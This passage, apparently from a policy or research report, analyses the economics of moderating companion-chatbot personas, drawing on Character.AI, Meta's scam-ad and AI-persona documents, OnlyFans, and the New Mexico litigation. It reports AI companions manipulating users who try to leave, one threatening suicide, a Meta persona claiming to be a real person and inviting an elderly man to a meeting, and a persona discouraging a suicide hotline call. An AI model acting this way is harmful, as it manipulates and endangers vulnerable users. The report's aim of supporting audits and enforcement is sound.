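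Accounts belonging to under-18s won't transfer, which slightly raises the price per account sold. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that state attorneys general count 2.1 million minors among 21 million American accounts. Bidding opened at $10 million.

The winning bid works out to about $2.06 to $2.70 per monthly user, roughly 95% less than the $50 implied in 2025. Bankruptcy sales usually produce low prices, and this buyer is taking on a business that was losing $8–9 million a month. The price also covers the brand and the software, so the users alone may be worth even less. A platform's incentive to protect popular personas can therefore weaken sharply when investors lose confidence, even if the personas remain as popular.

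Conversations also have value as training data. Eom and colleagues describe how companion companies use intimate chats to refine their models, which then draw out further disclosures. There is no published estimate of what a month of one user's chats is worth for this purpose, so any estimate of v that leaves out this value is probably somewhat low.

### How much engagement leaves with a persona

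The share s is the hardest term for an outsider to estimate, because users rarely say why they left. Sudden changes in a platform's rules provide some clues.

In February 2023, Replika stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play. That month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, so the expected penalty for sexual content had probably risen. Eom and colleagues describe users' grief and distress when their companions seemed to have become someone else. In March, the company restored the feature, but only for people who had signed up before 1 February.

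This partial reversal fits the keep-up condition well. Many existing users might have left without the feature, because they had formed attachments and often paid for a subscription. New users had never had the feature and had less to miss. The company may therefore have decided that the value of keeping the feature exceeded the risk only for existing users. It may also have felt that it owed something to people who had paid for the feature. It published no figures on departures.

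An estimate of s based on Replika is probably too high for a persona in a public catalogue. A Replika user has one companion, which the company changed without their consent. Someone who loses a persona on Character.AI can choose from many similar ones or upload a copy. Some users will still move to a more permissive service.

Character.AI's changes in 2026 caused a widespread backlash. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of hostile Reddit posts, as well as several forums for people who wanted to find alternatives or fight the changes. A company thread about a new model had about 1,000 comments, almost all negative. However, the company had added content filters, age checks, ads and usage limits at around the same time, and had replaced several popular models, and many of the complaints were about the new model. The backlash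 therefore doesn't show how many people left because of the filters, and people who complain don't always leave.

According to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, an earlier chief executive, Karandeep Anand, reported 20 million monthly users who spent 80 minutes a day on the platform. Adams reported 12 million who spent 120 minutes. If the two used the same definitions, users fell by 40% but total time fell by only 10%, from 1.6 billion minutes a day to 1.44 billion. Light users may have left while heavy users stayed. An investigator should therefore measure s in messages or time, because counting lost accounts could greatly overstate the loss.

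A platform's own logs would give a much better estimate. Suppose a platform removes a persona, and over the next month the persona's users send 12% fewer messages across the whole service. Similar users of personas that stayed up send 4% fewer, so the removal accounts for 8 percentage points of the drop. If the removed persona's users had sent it 40% of their messages, s is 0.08 / 0.40, or 20%. The other 80% of the persona's engagement moved elsewhere on the platform.

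Removals unrelated to safety would be especially useful. Koebler reports that in 2025 Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using its characters. Users of any personas removed as a result were not unusually likely to be seeking harmful content, so their behaviour would show how much engagement a platform loses when it removes a well-liked character. A litigator could then make the same comparison for violating personas.

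### Whether harmful content holds attention

A violating persona is worth more to protect if the violation itself keeps people talking. The best causal evidence that harmful material can do this comes from social media. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues gave volunteers a browser extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group over six weeks. That group spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements than the other volunteers.

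The result is relevant to s because users could still scroll through everything else. Less toxic posts did not fully replace the hidden ones, so some engagement left the sites. But the experiment hid posts in a feed, not conversations with personas. The same increase in use could also make money for Facebook and lose it for Character.AI because of the compute cost.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 replies to users who were saying goodbye on six popular companion apps. They found no manipulative replies on Flourish, a wellbeing app. On the other five, 37.4% of replies used manipulation to keep users from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, so it seems to depend heavily on how a company builds its product.

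In experiments with American adults, such replies produced up to 14 times as many messages after the goodbye as a neutral reply. People stayed more out of curiosity or anger than enjoyment, and some of the tactics made them more inclined to quit the app. A manipulative companion may therefore increase M this month and reduce it later. However, the study examined the apps' replies in general and did not compare personas that broke a rule with personas that followed it.

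Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found similar behaviour in interviews and chat excerpts from people who had dated an AI companion when they were 18 to 25. Companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Many platforms' rules would forbid that threat. The study had only 16 participants, some of them contacted because they had posted about their experiences, so we can't tell from it how common this behaviour is. It also did not measure whether such threats kept people on the app.

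Rauh and colleagues examined the design of the apps Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script on each one, before and after paying, and two others independently labelled the recordings. All five apps used dark patterns, interfaces that benefit the designer at the user's expense. HiWaifu, for example, played a full-screen video advertisement each time the user opened a chat. The companies designed these patterns themselves, so removing a persona would leave them in place.

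Two of the observations do concern personas. Linky's opening screen featured characters whose descriptions suggested incest, and HiWaifu recommended similar characters whenever the user closed a chat. Such recommendations probably make it easier to replace a removed persona, which would reduce s and make enforcement cheaper. Rauh and colleagues did not measure how either feature affected use.

For user-made personas, the closest evidence is still the correlation Wei and colleagues found between popularity and unsafe answers, which could arise because users are drawn to the violations or because they like dark fiction. Removing the rule-breaking instructions from half of a group of personas would show whether the violations themselves attract users, but only a platform could easily run that experiment.

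### Working one persona through the condition

The jealous-boyfriend persona from the earlier example threatens users who try to end a chat. An auditor might read its message counter twice, 30 days apart, and find 20 million new messages. At 2,500 messages per user per month, the persona has as much engagement as 8,000 average users, so M is 8,000. If s is 10%, the platform would lose the engagement of 800 average users by removing the persona.

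A moderator needs 12 minutes to review the persona, at $30 an hour. That is $6, or $0.25 a month over two years. Suppose the chance of a penalty is 1 in 10,000 each month and the penalty would be $5 million. The expected penalty is then $500 a month. The values of s, q and F are invented, but most of the values of v come from the estimates above:

| Assumption about value | v per month | s × M × v | What the platform does |
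|---|---|---|---|
| Average user, 2026 cash figures | −14¢ | −$112 | Removes it |
| Average user, computing capacity already paid for | 44¢ | $352 | Removes it |
| One in five departing users is a subscriber, ignoring advertising | $1.42 | $1,136 | Leaves it up |
| Investors value a user at $50, 2025 cash figures | $1.70 | $1,360 | Leaves it up |
| A buyer values a user at $2.06, 2026 cash figures | −5¢ | −$40 | Removes it |

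The answer here depends on how much a user is worth. The review cost, at $0.25 a month, is too small beside the other amounts to affect it. If the platform leaves this persona up, it is probably because the persona's users subscribe unusually often or because the company wants to impress investors with its growth. A litigator could test both explanations by requesting the persona's subscription figures and the company's investor presentations.

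The other terms matter once v is positive. When investors value a user at $50, the platform would remove the persona if s were below about 3.7%, if the persona generated less engagement than about 2,900 average users, or if the monthly chance of a penalty rose above roughly 1 in 3,700. When v is negative, extra popularity strengthens the case for removal.

The chance of a penalty can change quickly. If a regulator receives a complaint that names the persona, and the monthly chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty becomes $5,000 a month. Under every assumption in the table, the platform then does better by removing the persona.

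## What internal documents show about leniency towards profitable accounts

Companion platforms have disclosed few of their internal decisions, so the best evidence on how companies weigh revenue against penalties comes from larger businesses. Leaks and lawsuits have revealed documents from Meta and OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography. Meta's advertising documents contain the most figures. Its documents on AI personas concern a product much closer to a companion platform but contain hardly any revenue figures.

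### Scam advertisers at Meta

In late 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters published a series of reports on internal Meta documents from the previous four years. The Pulitzer Prizes website reproduces the reports on its page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta staff projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of the year's revenue, or $16 billion. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he gave no corrected figure.

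Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. A threshold like this depends on how a company weighs two kinds of mistake. Let A be the cost of banning an honest advertiser, B the cost of keeping a fraudulent one, and p the probability of fraud. Banning is the better choice when:

p × B > (1 − p) × A

By banning advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain they were fraudulent, Meta acted as if a wrongful ban cost it 19 times as much as a missed fraudster. That may be accurate for Meta's own finances, since an honest advertiser can bring in revenue for years and victims bear most of the cost of a scam. A high threshold doesn't by itself favour big spenders.

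Meta charged suspects who fell below the threshold more to win ad auctions, a measure its staff called "penalty bids". In the keep-up condition, this lowers M, because suspects win fewer auctions, and raises v, because each win costs them more. Stone said the aim was to reduce scams, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Meta still kept some income from advertisers it thought were probably fraudsters.

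In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Ads that Meta considered a higher legal risk were earning $3.5 billion every six months, so the limit was less than 4% of the revenue from those ads. Revenue lost when legitimate ads were mistakenly blocked also counted towards the limit. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

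A limit of this kind can override the keep-up condition, because the team has to stop once it has used up its allowance, even if the next scammer exposes the company to a penalty larger than the revenue that scammer brings in. But Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and other prohibited ads from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a reduction about 19 times the size of the limit. The limit and the planned cut are compatible only if other teams did most of the cutting or other advertisers bought most of the freed ad space.

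Meta staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, and one wrote in November 2024 that the $3.5 billion almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". At $7 billion a year, Meta would earn more by keeping these ads than by removing them, even with a $1 billion fine every year, if removal cut that revenue by more than about 14%. According to the same document, the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy.

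The cost of finding scammers seems to have mattered less to Meta than the revenue from them. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its total revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels. Spread over four years, the verification cost is $500 million a year, less than the highest fine staff expected and far less than the possible loss of revenue. Tolerance therefore explains Meta's reluctance better than neglect does.

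Meta earned no advertising fees from fraudsters' private messages, so neglect better explains how it handled them. Safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports of these messages each week and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The company had also laid off staff and told safety teams to limit their use of computing resources. Stone said Meta had since expanded its anti-scam staff, cut user reports of scam ads by 58% in 18 months and removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

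In 2024 Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Ads that broke Meta's rules on fraud and banned products brought in about $342 million a year there, so 1,900 fines would have wiped out that revenue. Staff calculated that the fines could exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify advertisers. Taiwan collected only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, so the threat probably had far more effect than the fines. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue by showing the blocked ads to people in other countries.

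### Strikes, protected agencies and the growth team

Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had collected at least eight flags for financial fraud. Some larger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes, or recorded violations, and stay active. This suggests leniency towards profitable accounts, but larger advertisers also run more ads. For example, 500 strikes from 100,000 ads is a violation rate of 0.5%, while eight strikes from 40 ads is a rate of 20%.

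In 2024 Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta charged the company higher prices but kept selling it ads. It told Reuters that it later ended the relationship but did not say when.

Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, and its treatment of them resembles the protection of popular personas on companion platforms. When Meta's systems flagged an ad from one of these agencies, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Meta often removed other advertisers' flagged ads immediately.

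In May 2025 Meta staff sampled 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from protected accounts. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, and wanted to check first that colleagues working on ad growth did not object.

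The staff also expected the advertisers to return through other accounts. In that case, closing the accounts would have cost Meta little, but the staff still wanted the growth team's agreement. Meta said the figures were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

Meta had shown the year before that it could do more. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%, a difference of about $1.8 billion on annual sales of $18.4 billion. Meta disbanded the team after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave his views, and the share had risen to 16% by mid-2025. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

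These documents are strong evidence that a large company can work out how much revenue enforcement would cost it. But advertisers pay Meta directly, so its staff can look up what an account is worth, whereas a companion platform has to estimate a persona's value from its users.

The sums are also much smaller. In the earlier example, the jealous-boyfriend persona was worth at most about $1,400 a month to its platform, while four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month. A companion company is therefore less likely to protect a single persona than a group, such as its most-used characters or the creators it pays for engagement.

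### Cross-check and the defence of extra review

Meta had given prominent accounts special treatment for years through a programme called cross-check. Meta normally removes a post that its systems identify as breaking the rules, but a post by someone on a cross-check list stayed up until more reviewers had looked at it. From late 2021 the company also gave some posts extra review because of their content, regardless of who had written them.

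The former Facebook employee Frances Haugen and the *Wall Street Journal* made Meta's cross-check programme public. Her disclosures showed that it covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) defends the system as a way to prevent "potential over-enforcement". This is a serious argument, because Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, and even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. Wrongly removing a newspaper's post affects far more readers than wrongly removing one person's holiday photo, so a second review of the newspaper's post is more useful.

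Meta asked the Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its moderation decisions, to examine the cross-check programme. In its December 2022 opinion, the Board accepted that moderation mistakes were a problem but found that cross-check appeared "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to protect human rights. Meta had clear criteria for admitting business partners and government leaders, but journalists and civil society groups had no clear way to get on the lists. Reviewers of listed accounts could also apply exceptions that were rarely considered for ordinary users' posts.

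The Oversight Board found two problems with Meta's defence that cross-check made moderation more accurate. Meta gave it no information showing that the company tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so there was no proof that the extra review improved accuracy. The review also took more than five days on average, and the posts stayed fully visible when they were likely to spread fastest.

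Popularity makes a wrongful removal more harmful, but it also makes a delay more harmful when the post does break the rules. The jealous-boyfriend persona receives about 670,000 messages a day, so a five-day review would allow another 3.3 million. A platform can reduce both risks by demoting a persona while a moderator decides. For the most serious cases, the Board recommended the stricter step of removing or hiding the post during the review. Its 32 recommendations also included ending protection for commercially important users who often broke the rules. Meta renamed the main list-based part of the programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024.

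Cross-check is a closer match to companion platforms than scam advertising is, since it protected accounts because of their audience as well as their spending. But five extra days of review are a smaller share of a persona's total use than of a post's, because most posts lose their audience within days and a persona can keep its users for years. The more serious risk on a companion platform is that a review is never completed.

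### Warnings for successful OnlyFans accounts

In 2021 BBC News obtained internal documents that it described as an OnlyFans "compliance manual". According to the BBC report, as republished by MyJoyOnline, staff could give several warnings to an account that had posted illegal content before deciding whether to close it, and were asked in the documents to be more lenient towards successful accounts. Moderation and child-protection specialists told the BBC that this amounted to some "tolerance" of accounts that posted illegal content.

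OnlyFans replied that the papers were not manuals or "official guidance", and that it did not tolerate breaches of its terms. Citi Newsroom's version of the report adds that moderators removed the illegal content and gave the account the warnings. BBC News' *Young children exploited on OnlyFans, says US agent* has since repeated the finding about multiple warnings.

OnlyFans takes 20% of what subscribers pay, so if a creator's subscribers pay $20,000 a month, the company gets $4,000. Deleting one video might lose a little of that, but closing the account could lose nearly all of it if the subscribers follow the creator to another site. A company that cares about revenue would therefore remove the video and leave the account open, which is what the documents describe.

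Companion platforms face a similar choice between removing a persona and suspending its author. Character.AI's decision not to suspend the author of the school-shooter personas is a poor parallel, because those personas probably earned very little. The comparison with OnlyFans works better for platforms that pay creators by message volume, because those companies already record how much each creator is worth to them. The OnlyFans evidence is also weaker than the evidence on Meta, because OnlyFans disputes the documents' status.

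### The rules for Meta's AI personas

The Pulitzer Prizes also republished two Reuters reports from August 2025 on Meta's chatbots. One gives more detail on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", the internal document that permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages. It gave examples of permitted romantic role-play with minors, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

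Stone said that the examples were errors and that Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but he admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. A moderator who followed the internal standards would approve a persona that Meta's stated policy forbade, regardless of its popularity. This underenforcement would affect popular and little-used personas alike, so an auditor comparing their removal rates would not detect it.

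After Reuters asked about the document in early August 2025, Meta deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. It kept the passages that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults, and declined to share the revised version.

The standards also did not stop a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or suggesting a meeting. One of Meta's own personas, "Big sis Billie", did both with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had had a stroke. In March 2025 he fell on his way to the address it had given him and died three days later. Four months after his death, the persona was still inviting a Reuters reporter on dates. Meta declined to comment on the death. Meta had written both the persona and the rules, so this was a product decision rather than leniency towards a popular user's creation.

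Some evidence suggests that engagement influenced these decisions. Two current or former employees told Reuters that in 2024 Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious with digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment. Their account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it doesn't show what Meta thought the extra engagement was worth.

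### The celebrity personas

Later that month, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of personas on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that imitated famous people. The personas routinely made sexual advances, and many insisted they were the real person. Some produced intimate images of the adults they imitated. Users had made many of the personas with Meta's tool, including one of a 16-year-old actor that generated a shirtless picture of him.

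Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but Stone said that celebrity characters were acceptable if they were labeled as parody. Some had no label, so they broke the rule even on his interpretation. A search for the names of well-known actors and singers would have found them easily, so this is a fairly clear case of underenforcement. Stone also attributed the images of female celebrities in lingerie to Meta's failure to enforce its own policies.

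A product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three of the personas, including two of Taylor Swift. Users had interacted with her chatbots more than 10 million times. Stone said the chatbots were for product testing, though a test with that many interactions is hard to distinguish from an ordinary release. Meta removed her personas shortly after Reuters began trying them, and deleted about a dozen celebrity chatbots, labelled and unlabelled, shortly before Reuters published its article. Stone declined to explain the removals.

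At the rate estimated earlier for Character.AI, 10 million messages would bring in about $1,800, so Meta was unlikely to be protecting the employee's personas for their direct revenue. It may have valued them as a way to make its new companion feature popular, or its moderators may not have looked at a colleague's work. The quick removals show that Meta could act once a reporter was asking questions. However, Reuters did not compare these personas with little-used ones, so we can't tell whether their popularity had protected them.

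### What the New Mexico filings say

More of Meta's internal discussion came out through a child-safety lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought in 2023. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Meta called handing over its chatbot records so close to the trial "entirely infeasible", but that Torrez won the dispute in November 2025.

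Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors, court filing* (2026) describes emails and messages that the state made public in January 2026. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic AI characters who were under 18, which he did not think was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block this. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the AI division's leaders had refused and called it a "Mark decision". Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions.

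The filing quotes other people's accounts of Zuckerberg's views, from messages and meeting notes, but nothing he wrote himself. Some of these accounts don't support the state's case. According to one message, he thought chatbots should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers and adults should not have romantic chats with under-18 characters. Stone cited this in Meta's defence and accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents. Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026 while it worked on a new version.

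The messages are good evidence that product leaders overruled safety staff on parental controls, but weaker evidence of a financial motive. According to notes from a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted to emphasise "choice and non-censorship" and be less restrictive than staff had proposed. He might have wanted this for its own sake, or because looser rules keep people chatting. To tell which, an investigator would need the usage and revenue forecasts that Meta's staff prepared for the feature.

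New Mexico eventually won orders for $942 million against Meta, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), but that total covers Meta's social networks and far more than its chatbots. The judge rejected Meta's claim to be surprised that people had not used its chatbots as instructed, and found such misuse "reasonably expected".

### Records to request from a companion platform

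Regulators and litigators can ask companion companies for the same kinds of records. The equivalent of Meta's 0.15% limit would probably concern engagement. For example, managers might approve a new safety filter only if it reduces messages per user by less than 1%. Such limits can have an innocent purpose, since a filter that suddenly blocks 5% of chats may be faulty. Investigators should therefore ask whether the limit still applies after moderators have confirmed that the blocked personas break the rules, because in that case the company is limiting correct enforcement.

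Strike records need to come with each creator's message count and earnings. A creator with 30 strikes over 10 million messages has three strikes per million, while one with three strikes over 20,000 messages has 150 per million. A higher strike limit for the first creator might be reasonable for mild breaches, but not for serious ones, where a single breach is enough to justify removal. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to disable an adult's accounts after one finding of child sexual exploitation, however much those accounts earn.

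Growth staff often know the creators, so they may have good reasons to comment on a removal, but it matters whether they can also block it. A company's approval software or chat logs should show who had to agree before a moderator could remove a heavily used persona, and how often safety staff withdrew a proposed removal after hearing from the growth team. If safety staff withdrew proposals more often for personas that brought in more subscribers, even when the breaches were equally serious, revenue probably influenced the decisions.

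If the company says extra review prevents wrongful removals, it should have records of how often second reviewers overturned the first decision and how long each review took. Reviewers who don't know how popular the personas are can then recheck a sample of those cases. If they find violations in most of the personas the company cleared, the extra review was protecting rule-breakers.

An investigator should also ask whether staff track the searches that outsiders make. When regulators in Japan were searching Meta's public ad library for scams in 2024, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Staff wrote that they aimed to make such ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Meta later used the method in other countries. Stone said this wasn't misleading,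 since deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platform.

The deletions removed real scams, but they also made the search results look cleaner than the platform as a whole. A companion platform could likewise clean up the results for "licensed therapist" or the names of school shooters, search terms that reporters and campaigners have already published. An auditor should keep some search terms private and compare their results with those for the published ones.

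## Telling whether a platform cannot enforce its rules or chooses not to

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal records before a lawsuit, and without those records they can't distinguish a persona that moderators never found from one that a manager decided to keep. Companies tend to blame the size of the task. In the keep-up condition, this means claiming that c, the cost of finding and removing a persona, is high. A company that cannot enforce a rule could not pay this cost whatever the penalty, while a neglectful company could pay it but expects to lose less by leaving the persona up.

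### The case for inability

According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which relies on a press report, Character.AI had more than 100 million characters in August 2025, and users chatted with them for over 2 billion minutes a month. If a moderator could read chats ten times as fast as users produce them and worked 150 hours a month, reading everything would take about 22,000 moderators. The company's chief executive reported 80 minutes per user per day, which would imply more than 20 times as much chat.

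Software has to do most of the checking, and it makes mistakes. Suppose one persona in a thousand breaks a rule, and a very good filter catches 95% of these violators and wrongly flags 1% of the other personas. In a catalogue of 100 million, it would flag 95,000 violators and 999,000 personas that broke no rule, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. Checking the flags at 12 minutes each would take about 219,000 hours and cost $6.6 million, more than a fifth of Character.AI's annual revenue in mid-2025.

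Fiction makes the errors worse, because a crime story and a real threat can use the same words. Chai told Australia's online safety regulator that it avoids sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text's mood is positive or negative, as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". Chai instead tries to classify what the user wants from the conversation. Some violations appear only in private chats. Dupré recalls that a persona called "Angel to Dead" discouraged a tester from contacting a suicide hotline. A moderator could not have learned this from the persona's name and picture.

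The trust and safety teams are also very small. The regulator asked four companies how many people worked on trust and safety on 30 September 2025, and published their answers without checking them in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The user totals in this table come from other estimates, so the ratios are rough.

| Company | Trust-and-safety staff | Monthly users | Users per staff member |
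|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 20 million | 540,000 |
| Chai | 6.5 | 10 million | 1.5 million |
| Chub AI | None dedicated | No reliable estimate | – |
| Nomi | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | No reliable estimate | – |

Only 16 of 37 Character.AI workers were moderators, and 11 of those moderators were contractors. Character.AI had 1.25 million users and more than 6 million personas per moderator.

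A company chooses how many people to hire. If Character.AI's 37 staff each cost $150,000 a year, the team cost about $5.6 million, less than 5% of what the company was spending on compute.

The number of confirmed user reports also looks manageable. From July to September 2025, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports of pornography, 1,527 of child sexual exploitation and 642 of self-harm material, according to eSafety. That is about five per moderator per working day, which would take an hour if each took 12 minutes. But moderators also had to read the reports they rejected, and if only one report in eight was valid, reports would have filled the whole day. An investigator therefore needs the total number of reports as well as the number confirmed.

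A platform can argue convincingly that it cannot enforce its rules across its whole catalogue, because no company could find every violating persona among 100 million. That argument is much weaker for a persona that the company promotes, that somebody has reported, or that millions of people use. Four tests can show whether a violating persona is in one of these groups and how the company treats it.

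### Does the platform recommend the persona?

A company that recommends a persona has already picked it out of the catalogue. In early 2025, Character.AI emailed an account that Futurism's reporters had registered as a 14-year-old's. Dupré reports in *Character.AI Says It's Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* that the subject line announced a message from "Vladislav Ribnikar", the name of the Belgrade primary school where a 13-year-old boy killed ten people in 2023. The persona put the user in a class with the killer and eight of the girls he had murdered, all listed by first name. It had hundreds of thousands of chats.

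The email doesn't prove that anyone at Character.AI had looked at the persona. The reporters had briefly chatted with the persona from the same account, so the email was probably an automatic reminder. The software that sends these reminders may have no information about what a school's name means.

The company had announced in December 2024 that it would limit under-18s to personas that its trust and safety team had reviewed. Either a moderator had approved this persona, the limit did not yet work, or it did not cover the company's own emails. The size of the catalogue explains none of these failures, because a platform can refuse to promote any persona that nobody has reviewed.

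Character.AI did not answer the reporters' questions, but it deactivated the persona soon after they contacted the company. It left the creator's profile online, along with other personas based on the same shooting, even though the reporters had told the company about this kind of persona more than a month earlier.

An auditor who repeats this test should use new accounts, chat only with ordinary personas and spend a month recording everything that the home page, search suggestions and emails promote. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether the platform is recommending a persona or reminding the user of an earlier chat. A regulator can get a more precise measure by asking the company how many times it promoted each persona after moderators upheld the first report about it.

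### Does it act faster for copyright owners?

In December 2024, the same month Futurism published its investigation of school-shooter personas, Character.AI deleted a large group of Warner Bros. Discovery characters, including popular personas from Harry Potter and Game of Thrones. Users were furious. Dupré reports in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* that the company told Futurism it takes "swift action" against reported characters that break copyright law or its policies. In 2025, the company said it had also removed Disney's characters after a legal demand from Disney.

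Character.AI removed the killer personas that reporters had named but left many others up, although it could search for "Adam Lanza" as easily as "Harry Potter".

The company gave up the Harry Potter personas and left the killers up, which is evidence of neglect rather than tolerance. The Harry Potter personas were worth far more to it. Even half a million messages with the Belgrade persona would have brought in only about $90 at the rate estimated earlier. A company that was mainly protecting its engagement would have fought to keep the Harry Potter personas and deleted the killers. It most likely did the opposite because the expected penalty, q × F, was much larger for copyright. A film studio knows what it owns and can afford to sue, while the parents of a murdered child may never learn that the persona exists.

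Part of the difference has innocent explanations. A studio's lawyers may send a list of links, so the platform doesn't have to search for the personas. It is also easier to decide who owns Harry Potter than whether a role-play about Columbine promotes violence or explores it. An auditor can test how much the detail of a complaint matters by sending safety reports as detailed as a studio's letter, with a direct link, the exact rule broken and a line of evidence for each persona. If the platform then removes these personas as quickly as it removes copyrighted ones, the quality of the complaint explains most of the gap.

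Character.AI also managed to sort its popular personas by type. In early 2025, Futurism's test accounts for users aged 14, 16 and 17 could no longer open personas based on Twilight, The Hunger Games or real people such as Jeff Bezos and Billie Eilish, but an adult account still could. Some of the blocked personas had millions of views, and many of the platform's users were minors, so the change probably reduced use of the platform a lot.

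The company faced two lawsuits over such personas at the time. Dupré suggests that it was trying to limit its liability, though it did not reply to her questions. Whatever the reason, the company could identify whole categories of popular personas and was willing to lose some engagement with them.

### Would reviewing the most used personas be cheap?

A platform can protect most of its users without checking every persona. In many popularity rankings, the second item gets roughly half as much use as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. If personas follow this pattern, the 10,000 most used on a platform with 100 million would receive about half of all chats. An auditor can replace this assumption with real data by comparing a month's increase in the public chat counters with the platform's total message volume.

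Software can shorten the queue. The program that Wei and colleagues trained reached an F1 score of 0.81, which combines precision (P), the share of flags that are correct, with recall (R), the share of unsafe personas caught:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Quite different programs can have the same F1 score. A program with precision and recall of 0.81 scores 0.81, and so does one with precision of 0.70 and recall of 0.96. A platform that has people check every flag should prefer the second program, because a false alarm takes only a 12-minute review, while a missed violator stays online.

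The F1 score also depends on how common violators are. If the program catches 81% of violators and wrongly flags 19% of other personas, its F1 is 0.81 when half of the personas are violators. If only 10% of the 10,000 most used personas break a rule, the program, at the same rates, flags 810 of the 1,000 violators and 1,710 of the other 9,000 personas. Its precision drops to 32% and its F1 to 0.46.

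Even so, the review is cheap. This table uses the same assumptions and moderators paid $30 an hour:

| Most used personas | Share of all chats | Review all of them | Review only flagged ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 200 hours, $6,000 | 50 hours, $1,500 |
| 10,000 | 52% | 2,000 hours, $60,000 | 504 hours, $15,100 |
| 100,000 | 64% | 20,000 hours, $600,000 | 5,040 hours, $151,000 |

Character.AI's 16 moderators together work about 2,400 hours a month, so they could review the 10,000 most used personas in less than a month without any software. The review would cost $60,000, or 0.6% of the company's monthly compute bill in 2025.

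Twelve minutes per persona may be too short, since some of the therapist personas gave dangerous advice only late in a long conversation. At an hour per persona, the review would take the team about four months and cost $300,000. The time would be a burden if the moderators had other work, but the cost is still only 3% of one month's spending on compute.

The platform would also have to keep the review up to date, because new personas become popular and creators can edit old ones. One simple method is to review each persona when it passes 100,000 interactions, and again whenever its creator changes its definition. This rule would have triggered reviews of the Columbine persona with 157,400 chats, the Belgrade persona, and all five therapist and psychiatrist personas that Hengesbach and Winters tested. It would not have triggered a review of the Adam Lanza persona, which had 27,000 chats.

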